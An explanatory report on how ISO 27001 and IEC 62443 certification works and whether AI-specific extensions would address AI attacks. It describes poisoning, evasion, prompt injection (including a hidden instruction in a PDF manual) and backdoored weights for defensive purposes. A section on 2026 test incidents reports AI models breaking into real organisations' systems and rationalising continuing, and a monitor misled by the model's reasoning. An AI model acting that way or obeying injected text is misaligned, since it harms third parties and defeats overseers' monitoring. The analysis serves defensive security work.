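# Would AI-specific extensions to ISO 27001 and IEC 62443 change security certification?

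## How security certificates are issued under ISO 27001 and IEC 62443

ISO/IEC 27001 (ISO 27001 for short) is an international standard for how an organisation manages the security of its information, and companies of every kind hold certificates to it. IEC 62443 is a series of international standards on the security of industrial control systems, the computers and software that run power stations, waterworks and production lines. Makers of industrial equipment have their products certified to it. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish ISO 27001 jointly. The IEC develops the 62443 series with a committee of the International Society of Automation (ISA), a professional association in the United States.

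The committees behind ISO 27001 and IEC 62443 wrote them for conventional computer systems, not for systems that learn their behaviour from data. Once a committee has written a standard, an auditor compares a client with the text, and for a product a laboratory also runs tests. A certification body then issues a certificate. If the process works, the certified organisation or product suffers fewer breaches. An added AI clause would change little beyond the standard's wording if auditors did not understand it or no laboratory could test it.

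### ISO 27001 and its audit cycle

An ISO 27001 certificate covers an information security management system (ISMS), which consists of the policies, risk assessments and controls an organisation uses to manage information security. A control is any measure that modifies risk, such as a backup schedule, a locked server room or a rule about who may open customer files.

The organisation first defines the scope, which may be the whole company or a single data centre. To assess its risks, staff identify what could harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the information in scope, estimate how likely and serious each event would be, and compare the result with a threshold of acceptable risk, which the organisation sets itself. For risks above the threshold, the organisation chooses controls, puts them in place and monitors whether they work. The IEC describes these as steps to repeat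 continually, since assets and threats change.

To be certified under ISO 27001, an organisation must meet all the requirements in clauses 4 to 10. These clauses cover, in order, the organisation's context and scope, leadership, planning (including the risk assessment), resources and documents, operation, evaluation through internal audits and management reviews, and improvement.

The current edition of Annex A, from 2022, lists 93 controls: 37 organisational, 8 concerning people, 14 physical and 34 technological. The organisation chooses the controls its risks call for, from any source, and then compares them with Annex A to check that it has overlooked nothing. Its Statement of Applicability lists the controls it applies and gives a reason for each Annex A control it leaves out. For example, a firm that writes no software can exclude the control on secure coding. A company that trains AI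 models can add its own control against tampering with training data, and the auditor will check it like any other. The company is required to add this control only if its risk assessment shows a need for it.

Standards use "shall" for requirements and "should" for guidance, and an auditor can fail a client on a requirement but not on guidance. *Applying ISO/IEC 27001/2 and the ISA/IEC 62443 Series*, from the industry group ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance (ISAGCA), explains that ISO 27001 consists of requirements, while its companion ISO/IEC 27002 gives detailed advice on carrying out the controls. For example, a company without internal audits gets a finding against clause 9, but it can ignore a suggestion in ISO/IEC 27002 without a finding if its control does the job some other way. The same text about AI would therefore be a requirement for certification in ISO 27001 but only advice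 in ISO/IEC 27002.

ISO sells the standard but does not audit anyone. ISO (2009) states that it issues no certificates and has no control over the bodies that do, and that organisations may follow its standards without certification. A company that wants a certificate hires an independent certification body, which audits it in two stages. In Stage 1, the auditors mostly read documents, including the scope, the risk assessment and the Statement of Applicability, and judge whether the company is ready. In Stage 2, they check that the system runs as described by interviewing staff, inspecting premises and sampling records, such as the access rights of people who have left. They record a non-conformity wherever practice falls short of a requirement. The company must fix any major non-conformity before it can get the certificate, but needs only a credible plan for a minor one.

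The certificate lasts three years. Salesforce's *ISO/IEC 27001:2022 Certificate* (2025) describes the usual cycle, with a shorter surveillance audit of only part of the system every year and a renewal audit at the end.

The certificate that Bureau Veritas, a large certification body, issued to IBM is an example of what a customer sees. It lists IBM's original certification date as November 2015 and its latest renewal audit as November 2024. The scope is the ISMS that supports the "global development, deployment, management, and operations" of IBM's software, infrastructure, consulting, research and internal IT. The certificate also cites version 3.0 of the Statement of Applicability, dated 27 May 2026, so IBM revised its list of controls between two renewal audits. That list is a separate document, which a customer has to request to find out whether IBM applies a particular control, for AI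 or anything else.

### IEC 62443: zones, requirements and security levels

Industrial plants run on operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitors or controls physical processes. Office security practices can cause harm there. ISAGCA's examples include screen locks that shut operators out at an unsafe moment, antivirus software that does not work with plant equipment, patches that interrupt production, and routine backups whose network traffic blocks safety messages. IEC 62443 exists largely because of such differences. It does not require a plant to have an ISMS, but a plant that has one must coordinate its OT security with it.

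The series has more than a dozen parts, addressed to different parties. Five of them matter most for certification:

- Part 2-1 is for the plant's owner or operator (the "asset owner") and sets requirements for its security programme. ISA (2025) announced a new edition that adds a maturity model, a scale for how well established each practice is.
- Part 3-2 covers the risk assessment of a plant and its division into zones and conduits.
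- Part 3-3 lists technical requirements for a whole control system.
- Part 4-1 covers the process by which a supplier develops and maintains its products.
- Part 4-2 lists technical requirements for single components: embedded devices, network equipment, host computers and software applications.

A sixth, Part 2-4, applies to the contractors who integrate and maintain control systems.

A zone is a group of assets with shared security needs, and a conduit is a controlled channel between zones. A chemical plant might put its emergency shutdown controllers in one zone and its production planning computers in another, with a firewall on the conduit between them. An attacker who breaks into the planning computers still has to get past the firewall to reach equipment that can open a valve.

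The technical requirements in Parts 3-3 and 4-2 fall under seven headings, the foundational requirements (FRs):

1. Identification and authentication control: establishing who or what is connecting.
2. Use control: limiting what each user may do.
3. System integrity: preventing unauthorised changes to software and data.
4. Data confidentiality.
5. Restricted data flow: keeping traffic within its zones and conduits.
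6. Timely response to events: logging and reporting violations.
7. Resource availability: keeping the system running, including under attack.

Under each heading, the standard assigns specific requirements to four security levels (SLs), according to the strength of attacker each level is meant to withstand. Level 1 protects against casual or accidental violations. Level 2 protects against deliberate attackers with simple means and general skills. Level 3 protects against attackers with sophisticated means, moderate resources and knowledge of industrial control systems. Level 4 protects against attackers with the same means and knowledge, but with extensive resources and strong motivation.

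A zone's rating is a vector of seven numbers, one per foundational requirement, so the level can differ between requirements. One of the IEC's examples, SL = (3, 3, 3, 1, 2, 1, 3), sets level 3 for authentication, use control, integrity and availability but only level 1 for confidentiality, which would suit a zone whose sensor readings are not secret. Old equipment often cannot meet a requirement directly. The standard then accepts a compensating countermeasure, such as a firewall in front of a controller that has no password function, which lets plants keep machinery for decades.

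The risk assessment under IEC 62443-3-2 sets a target security level for each zone. Parts 3-3 and 4-2 define capability levels, which describe what a properly configured system or component can achieve. A product certificate gives the capability level. Whether a plant reaches its target also depends on how engineers install the product and how operators run it.

### What a 62443 certificate covers

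Under IEC 62443, suppliers can get certificates for a development process (Part 4-1), a component (Part 4-2) or a control system (Part 3-3). Lin (2026), in *Comparing ISASecure, IECEE and Proprietary ISA/IEC 62443 Certification Schemes*, distinguishes three routes. ISASecure is a programme that grew out of ISA. The IECEE is the IEC's system for testing and certifying electrical equipment. Some certification bodies issue certificates under their own rules. ISASecure produced the comparison, so the paper is not a neutral guide to which route is best.

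ISASecure's *Building Secure Foundations and Strengthening Your Business Relationships through ISA/IEC 62443 Certifications* describes how a component is certified. Assessors first examine the supplier's development process, including how the supplier models threats, writes and tests code, controls changes and handles vulnerability reports. The certification body then defines the component and environment it will assess, and tests functions such as authentication, encryption, role-based access and audit logs against Part 4-2. Testers also try to break in, using publicly catalogued vulnerabilities and OT-specific attack scenarios. After reviewing the user documentation, the certification body decides whether to certify the component. If it passes, ISASecure adds it to a public register.

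To qualify for a system certificate, a product must consist of several components that a single supplier sells and supports as a whole, under version control. The certifier checks the product against the system requirements of Part 3-3 and all the process requirements of Part 4-1. ISASecure's *System Security Assurance (SSA)* adds vulnerability testing.

ISASecure has already adapted IEC 62443 certification once for a newer technology. With ISAGCA, it studied industrial devices that connect to the internet and found that Parts 4-1 and 4-2 and its existing component scheme covered 90% of what a certificate for these devices should check. To cover the rest, it wrote a separate scheme that adds some requirements, drops a few that do not apply, and replaces the four security levels with two tiers, Core (from level 2) and Advanced (from level 4). The scheme also requires periodic audits of how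 the supplier maintains the device after certification. ISASecure did not need the IEC to revise the standard first, so a scheme owner can change what a certificate means, at least within its own scheme.

In 2026 ISASecure added a scheme for plants in operation, which covers the owner's security programme, the control system and the contractors who service it. Steve Mustard, a former ISA president who leads its technical steering committee, says there was no way to independently assure that a facility was secure until then.

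The IECEE makes a similar division. It explains that its assessors can evaluate either whether an applicant has the capabilities that a part of the standard requires or whether the applicant has applied them to a specific product or installation. The IECEE's *Certificate of Conformity* (2023) for a system at the National Taiwan University of Science and Technology lists the number of requirements passed, the number the assessors judged not applicable, and the total. Two systems can therefore both be certified to Part 3-3 after being assessed against quite different numbers of requirements.

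### Management-system and product certificates

An ISO 27001 certificate is a management-system certificate, which means it attests that an organisation runs an audited process for finding and treating risks, not that any one product is secure. IBM's certificate, for example, covers the organisation that develops its software, but an auditor can grant it without trying to break into any of that software.

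A product certificate attests that a named product or version meets stated technical requirements. In ISASecure's published component register, Honeywell's C300 controller has eight rows, one for each release. Because certificates are this specific, someone has to decide whether the old result still holds when the maker changes the software.

Although Part 4-1 belongs to a product standard, a certificate to it is similar to an ISO 27001 certificate because it covers how a supplier works. Schweitzer Engineering Laboratories, an American maker of power-grid equipment, holds one for its development process. The certificate is valid company-wide, but it covers only specified versions of the process and does not certify any of the company's devices.

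### Accreditation

National accreditation bodies accredit certification bodies, which means they formally recognize them as competent and impartial. For ISO 27001, they assess certification bodies against ISO/IEC 27006, which includes rules on auditor competence. For ISASecure's schemes, the standards are ISO/IEC 17065 for certifying products and ISO/IEC 17025 for running a test laboratory, according to ISASecure's *Secure and Certify Your Products to ISA/IEC 62443*. Accreditation bodies follow ISO/IEC 17011 and review one another under international agreements, so that a certificate issued in Japan is recognized in Germany. The International Accreditation Forum (IAF) ran the agreement for certification bodies until it ceased operations on 1 January 2026. Its old pages, such as *2020 ISO Survey Results Published* (2021), now send visitors to its successor, Global Accreditation Cooperation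 Incorporated (Global ACI). Some companies still refer to the IAF. A paid announcement from October 2026, Business Standard's *Infomaze Elite achieves ISO/IEC 27001:2022 certification with consulting support from PopularCert*, cites it to vouch for an unnamed certification body.

### How many certificates there are

ISO surveys certification bodies every year. Global STD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) reports 96,709 valid ISO 27001 certificates, covering 179,877 sites, at the end of 2024. For 2020, ISO reported 44,486 certificates at 84,166 sites. The increase is not a clean measure of growth in ISO 27001 certification, because ISO (2017) warns that the totals fluctuate with the number of certification bodies that take part, and the count for ISO 9001, the much older quality-management standard, also rose by about three quarters between the 2020 and 2025 surveys. Global ACI's *ISO Survey 2025*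 (2026) counts more than 3.28 million certificates across all the standards it covers, and is the first edition to include ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard for AI.

Far fewer certificates exist for IEC 62443 than for ISO 27001, and nobody publishes a complete count. ISASecure's registers are current to 2026. Bureau Veritas (2022) breaks down the IECEE certificates as of September 2022, when there were roughly 150, up from four at the end of 2019.

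| What the certificate covers | Part | ISASecure entries, 2026 | IECEE certificates, September 2022 (Bureau Veritas) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service provider's capabilities | 2-4 | no separate scheme | 66 |
| Development process | 4-1 | 48 | 45 |
| Component | 4-2 | 97 | 23 |
| Control system | 3-3 | 7 | 9 |

These figures leave out certificates issued through other routes. Phoenix Contact, a German maker of industrial electronics, has a double-digit number of products certified to Part 4-2, and none of them appears in ISASecure's register. The register also overcounts, since it keeps entries from as far back as 2011 and lists one product twice.

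Of the 97 component entries, 66 are at security level 1, 26 at level 2, five at level 3 and none at level 4. All seven systems in ISASecure's register of control systems are at level 1. Most of this equipment is therefore certified only to withstand casual or accidental misuse.

Two of the level 2 components are servers that Eurotech, an Italian manufacturer, sells for running AI in factories. Their entries list the hardware family and the versions of the operating system and device software, but no AI model.

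### Attacks specific to AI

A server can pass every test in Part 4-2 and still run a model that an attacker can fool. AI-specific attacks exploit the behaviour a model has learned, as opposed to a flaw in the code or network around it. Five kinds come up repeatedly in discussions of AI security standards:

- Data poisoning is tampering with the data from which a model learns. Someone with access to a plant's maintenance records could relabel the readings of failing pumps as normal, so that a fault detector trained on those records stays silent when a pump fails.
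- Evasion is altering an input so that a finished model misjudges it. A few well-placed marks on a cracked part might lead an inspection camera to pass it.
- Prompt injection is slipping instructions into the text that a language model processes. In the direct form the user types them, as when a customer tells a support chatbot to disregard its rules and show someone else's order. In the indirect form they arrive in material from elsewhere, as when an invoice contains a hidden line telling the assistant that reads it to forward the company's emails.
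- Model extraction is copying a model by questioning it. A competitor could send thousands of queries to a paid prediction service and train its own model on the answers.
- Membership inference is working out whether a particular record was in the training data. If a hospital trained a model on patients with a certain disease, an outsider might tell from the model's unusual confidence about one person's data that this person was among them.

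## What the existing standards cover in an AI system and what they miss

Suppose a town's water-treatment plant uses two AI systems. One is a dosing model that recommends how much chlorine to add, based on the flow, acidity, temperature and cloudiness of the incoming water. An operator sees each recommendation and usually accepts it. The utility retrains the model every month on the plant's sensor history. The other is a maintenance assistant built on a language model that the utility downloaded from a public repository. It reads manuals, inspection reports and suppliers' documents, and opens work orders for the maintenance crew. The utility's ISO 27001 certificate covers both AI systems, and its control system is certified to IEC 62443-3-3.

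Different parts of the two standards apply to each of five attacks on this plant. The ISO 27001 numbers are Annex A controls, and the SR numbers are system requirements from IEC 62443-3-3.

| Attack | Closest ISO 27001 controls | Closest IEC 62443 requirements | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of the dosing model's weights | 8.3 information access restriction; 8.24 use of cryptography | SR 2.1 authorisation enforcement; SR 4.1 information confidentiality | Stops theft of the file |
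| Poisoning of the sensor history | 8.3; 8.15 logging; 8.31 separation of environments | SR 3.4 software and information integrity | Limits it |
| Evasion of the dosing model | 8.26 application security requirements | SR 3.1 communication integrity; SR 3.5 input validation | Mostly misses it |
| Instruction hidden in a supplier's PDF | 5.15 access control; 8.7 protection against malware | SR 2.1; SR 3.2 malicious code protection | Misses the injection, limits the damage |
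| Compromised model download | 5.19 to 5.23 on suppliers; 8.7; 8.19 installation of software | SR 3.2; Part 4-1 on externally provided components, if a vendor supplies the model | Stops malicious code, misses a backdoor in the weights |

### Five attacks on the plant

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds. They are stored as a file, which the existing standards protect like any other confidential file, through access rights and encryption. *Input threats*, part of a guide from the software security non-profit OWASP, describes defences for AI systems and notes how far ISO/IEC 27002 covers each one. It lists access control as fully covered.

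Protecting the file does not prevent model extraction, which anyone with permission to query the model can attempt. One of the main defences is to limit how often each user may query the model, and OWASP finds no control for this in ISO/IEC 27002. In OWASP's example, an attack that needs 10,000 queries takes about a week at one query a minute, which gives the defender time to notice. The dosing model is less exposed than an online service because only the plant's own sensors feed it. But losing the weights would make other attacks easier. An attacker with full knowledge of a model typically needs about a tenth as many queries to find an input that fools it, and can run them on the stolen copy.

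A contractor with access to the plant's database might poison the sensor history by changing old records so that cloudy water appears to have needed little chlorine. After the next retraining, the model would recommend too little chlorine when the water is cloudy. Control 8.3 restricts who can access the database, 8.15 keeps a record of who changed what, and SR 3.4 requires the system to detect unauthorised changes to stored information. None of them helps if the contractor had permission to edit the records, or if someone tampered with a sensor so that its readings were false from the start.

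Control 8.31 requires separate environments for development, testing and production. In conventional software, real data stays in production and developers work with made-up data. OWASP's *Development-time threats* points out that AI developers need real data for training, so sensitive data is in the development environment and the control only partly covers the problem. Ordinary data checks would catch an acidity reading of 70 but not a plausible false one. ISO and the IEC have a separate series on data quality for machine learning, ISO/IEC 5259, but OWASP considers its coverage minimal because it describes no way to detect malicious changes. Narrow poisoning is the hardest to find. If the contractor alters only the records for days with very cold water and very high flow, the model behaves normally in every usual test.

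Evasion does not require access to the training data. An attacker experimenting on a stolen copy of the model might find that slightly lowering the cloudiness reading and slightly raising the temperature reading makes the recommended dose fall sharply. SR 3.5 requires the control system to check the form and content of inputs that affect the process. A compliant system would therefore reject a temperature of 400 degrees, but it would accept the altered readings because each is plausible. OWASP finds no ISO/IEC standard that covers detecting such inputs yet. It adds that tools for flagging unusual inputs often miss them because the attacker chooses inputs that resemble normal ones.

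SR 3.1 helps against someone who alters readings on the network, but not against someone who tampers with the sensor itself. SR 3.6 requires that the system can set its outputs to a predetermined state when an attack makes normal operation impossible, but during an evasion attack the plant appears to be operating normally. The plant's best protection is probably a fixed minimum dose in the pump controller that the model cannot override. This idea comes from process-safety engineering, and Part 3-3 does not specifically require it.

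The fourth attack is hidden in a PDF pump manual, where a line of white text on a white page instructs any AI system reading it to open an urgent work order for disconnecting the chlorine alarm. A malware scanner finds nothing because the PDF contains no malicious code. Access control also allows the request, since the assistant has permission to open work orders. OWASP notes that authentication "confirms identity, not intent". Limiting queries doesn't help either, because a single attempt may succeed.

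The standards can still limit the damage. Under SR 2.1, the plant can restrict the assistant to opening work orders. At security level 4, SR 2.1 also requires a second person to approve actions that could seriously affect the process, but no system in ISASecure's register is certified to that level. The attack also fails if someone on the maintenance crew asks why the alarm has to come off.

The downloaded language model exposes the utility to two dangers. The first is that the file may contain malicious code that runs when someone loads it. Existing controls deal with this well, because staff can scan the file, open it on an isolated machine and watch for unexpected network traffic. In 2026 attackers used a similar route into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Episode II*, Beardslee's post on the blog of the security vendor Securonix, reports that a malicious dataset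 exploited the software that loads data and ran code on a processing machine. From there the attackers collected credentials and moved into internal systems. Using a dataset to deliver the code was unusual, but the rest of the intrusion was conventional.

The second danger is a backdoor trained into the weights, such as a phrase that makes the assistant drop its restrictions. A checksum or digital signature confirms that the utility has the file the publisher released, but not that the publisher trained the model honestly. OWASP considers the ISO supplier controls sufficient for AI except that they omit data provenance, meaning records of where training data came from and who handled it. The controls also work mainly through contracts and reviews, and the utility has no contract with an anonymous uploader to a public repository.

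### Why these attacks get through

Conventional software can keep instructions and data apart. A programmer can write a database query so that the database treats whatever a customer types into the name field as a name, never as a command. A language model has no equivalent safeguard, because it receives the utility's instructions and the text of the pump manual as one sequence and has to infer from the content which parts to follow. Developers can train it to ignore instructions in documents, which makes a successful injection less likely but still possible.

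Flaws in learned behaviour are also hard to repair. Control 8.8, on technical vulnerabilities, suits cases where someone reports a flaw, the vendor issues a patch and the customer installs it. If an engineer discovers that the dosing model fails on certain readings, there is no faulty line of code to correct, because the behaviour depends on many weights at once. For the same reason, nobody can find a backdoor by reading the model. Retraining can help, but it may change other responses too. One method that OWASP describes, selective amnesia, first trains the model on wrong labels until it loses both its task and the backdoor, then retrains it on the task with a small set of clean data. After such a repair, the utility would have to test the whole model again.

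A language model is also hard to test because it can give different answers to the same input. The assistant might ignore the hidden instruction nine times and follow it the tenth, so a tester has to repeat the test many times and measure how often the assistant follows the instruction, whereas a single pass or fail would be enough for a login screen. This variation affects record-keeping too. OWASP notes that a log of the output alone is weak evidence, and recommends storing it with the input, the model version and the settings.

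The dosing model may be hard to test even if it always gives the same answer to the same input. Bezombes, Brunessaux and Cadzow (2023), in *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation*, a report for the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, explain that machine learning systems have too many possible inputs to test them all, and that a small change in input can greatly change the output. Such systems also make some mistakes even when they work as designed, so when the dosing model recommends a bad dose, the operator may not be able to tell an attack from an ordinary error.

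Finally, retraining changes the product. The plant gets a new dosing model every month, so a test result from January describes a model that has been replaced by February. Bezombes and colleagues consider the extreme case of continuous learning, in which a system keeps training on data from its own operation. A high-risk system that does this would need continuous data checks, continuous risk assessment and, where certification applies, continuous certification. In 2023 they considered this possible in principle but still a subject of research. They also noted that nobody had settled how often a system must retrain to count as learning continuously.

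### Whether guidance is enough

Bezombes and colleagues nevertheless argued that existing standards can cover much of AI security. They reasoned that AI is essentially software, so what applies to software also applies to AI if someone explains how. In their example, the measures against data manipulation in quality-assurance standards also work against some forms of poisoning, but the standards do not make this explicit. A guidance document could explain this without adding any controls. ISO/IEC 27090, then at an early stage of drafting, was to provide guidance on security threats to AI.

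One advantage of this approach is that a company can keep one ISMS and one audit. The approach also makes separate committees for AI and cybersecurity less likely to define the same property in conflicting ways, a risk Bezombes and colleagues warned about. It also avoids fixing requirements too early. Research on evasion and poisoning was still developing in 2023, and results from different studies were often not comparable, so a committee would have had trouble choosing a defence to require.

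The report does not claim that guidance would close every gap. It notes that ISO 27001 applies to an organisation, while the right measures for an AI system depend on that system. It also found that existing standards did not fully address how to trace data and models through their life cycles, or metrics and test procedures for machine learning. The report is more than three years old, and its age matters most for prompt injection, where the comparison with ordinary software is weakest. Its examples of AI attacks include poisoning, evasion and model theft, but not instructions hidden in text.

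OWASP's *General controls* takes a similar position on security management, holding that the ISO 27000 series fully covers the necessary processes if an organisation adds its AI assets to its ISMS. These assets include training data, weights and system prompts (the standing instructions a language model receives). The organisation must also consider attacks during development, attacks through inputs and conventional attacks on the running system. OWASP sees no need for a separate secure-development framework for AI. However, the guide's entries on individual defences repeatedly state that ISO/IEC standards do not cover them yet. An organisation can therefore have a complete risk-management process but still lack a standard for defending against evasion attacks.

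Others want to add the missing controls to the ISMS itself. In *Interplay of ISMS and AIMS in context of the EU AI Act*, Pötsch (2024) examined how to do this for IT-Grundschutz, the German government's detailed catalogue of security modules, which is compatible with ISO 27001. He listed the infrastructure, data and models that each common use of AI needs, and checked whether the 2023 edition of the catalogue had modules for them. Existing modules, such as those on cloud services, outsourcing, backups and general software, covered a good part. For the rest he proposed four new modules, on AI governance, data, models and platforms. He also cites other researchers who favour extending ISO 27001 or its wider family, largely to help companies meet the cybersecurity duties in the EU's AI Act.

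The best argument for new controls comes from how ISO 27001 uses Annex A. An organisation must treat the risks it identifies, and it compares its controls with Annex A to check that it has overlooked nothing. If the water utility's staff have never heard of prompt injection, they will leave it out of the risk assessment, and the comparison with Annex A will not reveal the gap. Guidance would help only if they read it, and an auditor could not fail them for ignoring it. If Annex A included a control for prompt injection, they would have to apply it or explain in the Statement of Applicability why they had left it out.

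This is a fairly strong argument that the extensions would get organisations to consider AI-specific attacks, but a weaker one that the attacks would then fail. Pötsch's comparison shows what the German catalogue leaves out, but he did not test whether organisations with the new modules suffer fewer successful attacks. A control can require the utility to protect its assistant against prompt injection, but no available technique prevents it completely.

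A third view is that the debate focuses on the wrong problem, because most AI incidents come from ordinary failures. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, a post on the Sophos blog, McKerchar argues that the security fundamentals of the past three decades still decide the outcome. Attackers usually take the easiest way in. Someone with a stolen administrator password can copy the weights, edit the training data and rewrite the assistant's instructions without knowing anything about machine learning. A small utility might do better to spend its money on access control and network separation than on a tool for detecting evasion. Sophos sells conventional security products, and McKerchar argues from recent incidents rather than a count of causes, so "most" remains unproven, though one of his cases is well documented.

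### Anthropic's test incidents of 2026

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the first three, and *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth and revised the explanation.

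All four happened in test environments that an outside partner, Irregular, had built. The model's task was to break into a fictional target's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to its prompt, it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

- Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with the same name as its fictional target. In four runs it attacked the company and continued after recognising that the systems were real. It reached a database with several hundred rows of production data.
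- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.
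- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task.

Proper network isolation would have prevented all four break-ins, a view Anthropic shares. Both standards already address this. Control 8.22 of ISO 27001 covers network segregation, and from security level 2 upwards, SR 5.2 of IEC 62443 requires zone boundaries to block all traffic that isn't expressly allowed. The victims' weaknesses were also ordinary, including weak passwords, services that required no login and a debug page that exposed credentials.

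An audit might still have missed the open connection. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about it, so their documents would presumably have described a sealed environment. To find the connection, an auditor would have had to ask someone to try reaching the internet from inside the environment.

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", which is close to McKerchar's view. That assessment relied on the models' written reasoning, in which they often called the internet a simulation. By September, Anthropic had studied the incidents more closely and changed its mind. It found problems in the models' own conduct, because they interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and were willing to cause harm to complete a task.

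The evidence for this comes largely from experiments in which researchers restarted a model partway through an incident and edited what it saw. When they made it clearer that the environment was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but kept attacking, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model may have stopped by luck, since it continued in most of the reruns. In a simulated version of such a test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. These results are Anthropic's assessment of its own products, although it has also agreed to an investigation by METR, an independent AI evaluation organisation.

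Neither ISO 27001 nor IEC 62443 has a requirement about this kind of conduct, and the closest general controls might not have caught it. ISO 27001's control 8.16 requires monitoring, but when Anthropic ran one of its monitors, a language model, over the record of the Mythos 5 incident, it flagged only about 1% of the actions. Mythos 5's written reasoning had led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. Without that reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. Other safeguards, which Anthropic applies to its released models but had left off for these tests, would have blocked the attack.

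Control 8.32 requires organisations to manage changes, which normally means testing and approving them. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that rewarded the model for stopping when it met a legitimate obstacle. Staff found the version without the exercises more usable, and its slightly worse results in alignment tests were within the normal variation between training runs, so Anthropic released that version. The company now says that leaving out the exercises was a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behaviour. An auditor would have found that the company had tested and approved the change.

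The four incidents are only weak evidence about the attacks on the water plant, because no outsider had poisoned the models or fed them hidden instructions. They do support McKerchar's view of the immediate cause. But separation is not always possible. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another case, reported by the UK's AI Security Institute in August, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet after the testers deliberately gave it access. The plant's maintenance assistant is in a similar position, because its job requires it to read outside documents and open work orders.

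## How ISO 27001 could be extended to AI

Suppose the water utility's risk assessment does not mention instructions hidden in documents, although its maintenance assistant reads suppliers' manuals every day. An ISO 27001 auditor can object that the assessment is incomplete. But the standard does not mention AI, so whether the auditor objects depends on what they know about language models.

ISO and the IEC can extend ISO 27001 to AI in four ways. They can publish guidance to accompany the standard, add AI controls to Annex A, write extra requirements for organisations that use AI, or write a separate management-system standard that auditors check in the same visit as ISO 27001.

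| Route | What an auditor could newly fail the utility for | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance alongside ISO 27001 | Nothing directly, but a risk assessment that omits known attacks becomes harder to defend | ISO/IEC 27090 in print since October 2026; ISO/IEC 27091 at final draft |
| New control in Annex A and ISO/IEC 27002 | Leaving out the control without a good reason, or claiming to apply it without doing so | Early discussion; new ISO/IEC 27002 perhaps in 2029 or 2030 |
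| Sector-specific requirements on top of ISO 27001 | Not meeting any of the added requirements | No ISO rules for writing them since 2023; national schemes for cloud and energy |
| Separate management-system standard | Not meeting that standard's requirements, which puts only that certificate at risk | ISO/IEC 42001 available since December 2023 |

### ISO/IEC 27090, the new guidance

ISO/IEC 27090, the guidance on threats to AI, was still an early draft when ENISA reported on AI standards in 2023. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27 (SC 27), the committee also responsible for ISO 27001 and ISO/IEC 27002, started work on it in 2022. ISS's *ISO/IEC 27090:2026* (2026), an entry in the catalogue of Serbia's standards institute, gives the publication date as 14 October 2026.

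ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, a web page written by a long-standing member of SC 27, describes the contents of that standard. Its three main clauses cover applying information security to AI systems (Clause 5), the ways an attacker can compromise them (Clause 6), and the defences, including how they affect one another (Clause 7). Annex A maps each attack to the assets it threatens and to stages in a system's life cycle. Annex B covers AI versions of conventional attacks, and Annex C covers federated learning, in which several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data.

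Clause 6 covers at least a dozen attacks, including data poisoning, evasion, prompt injection, model theft, membership inference, model inversion (reconstructing training data from a model's answers) and output injection (using a model's output to carry an attack into the software that receives it). Each gets about a page on how it works, what damage it could do, and how to detect and mitigate it, which is roughly the space ISO/IEC 27002 gives each of its controls. A page is enough for the utility's staff to learn that prompt injection exists and where to read more.

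ISO27001security criticises the standard for concentrating on deliberate attacks by capable outsiders and largely disregarding insider threats and accidents, such as design flaws, bugs and power failures. The standard also leaves out criminals' use of AI, attacks by one AI system on another, and the use of AI for defence.

Some of these omissions matter little, because an ISO 27001 risk assessment should already cover power failures and dishonest staff. When a contractor edits the plant's sensor history, ISO/IEC 27090 covers the poisoning and the ISMS covers the contractor's access. A more serious gap is that neither standard deals directly with an AI system that does harm without any attacker, as Claude did in Anthropic's test incidents.

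Organisations cannot be certified to ISO/IEC 27090 because it contains advice, not requirements. The title no longer makes this clear. ISS's *ISO/IEC FDIS 27090* (2026) lists the final draft that SC 27 registered in March 2026 as "Guidance for addressing security threats", but DIN's *ISO/IEC FDIS 27090* (2026) shows that "Guidance for" had been dropped by June. According to its scope, the committee draft in Genorma's *ISO/IEC CD 27090* (2024) "provides guidance for organizations", while the published standard only "aims to provide information" to them.

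### How guidance can enter an audit

ISO/IEC 27090 can still affect an ISO 27001 certificate, starting with the risk assessment. An auditor who has read ISO/IEC 27090 can ask how the utility's staff looked for risks to their AI systems. If the staff never considered prompt injection, the auditor can record a non-conformity against the risk-assessment clause of ISO 27001. The utility can no longer reply that the attack is too obscure. Control 5.7 further weakens that defence, since it requires organisations that apply it to collect and analyse information about threats.

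The utility would next choose its controls. It could adopt defences from ISO/IEC 27090 and list them in its Statement of Applicability, and would then have to carry them out. For example, the Statement might list a test of the assistant against hidden instructions before every update. If the auditor asked for the last three test records and the staff had none, the utility would have a non-conformity.

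A customer can also make the guidance a requirement. ISO 27001 requires an organisation to identify what its customers and other interested parties demand, and control 5.31 covers contractual duties. A hospital group could therefore require its software supplier to follow particular parts of ISO/IEC 27090, and the supplier's auditor could check whether the supplier does.

The organisation still has a good deal of freedom, because it sets its own threshold for acceptable risk. The utility could rate prompt injection as unlikely, note that the maintenance crew reviews every work order, and accept the risk. An auditor can challenge the reasoning but cannot impose a stricter threshold. Guidance is therefore effective at getting organisations to list an attack as a risk, but much less effective at getting them to defend against it.

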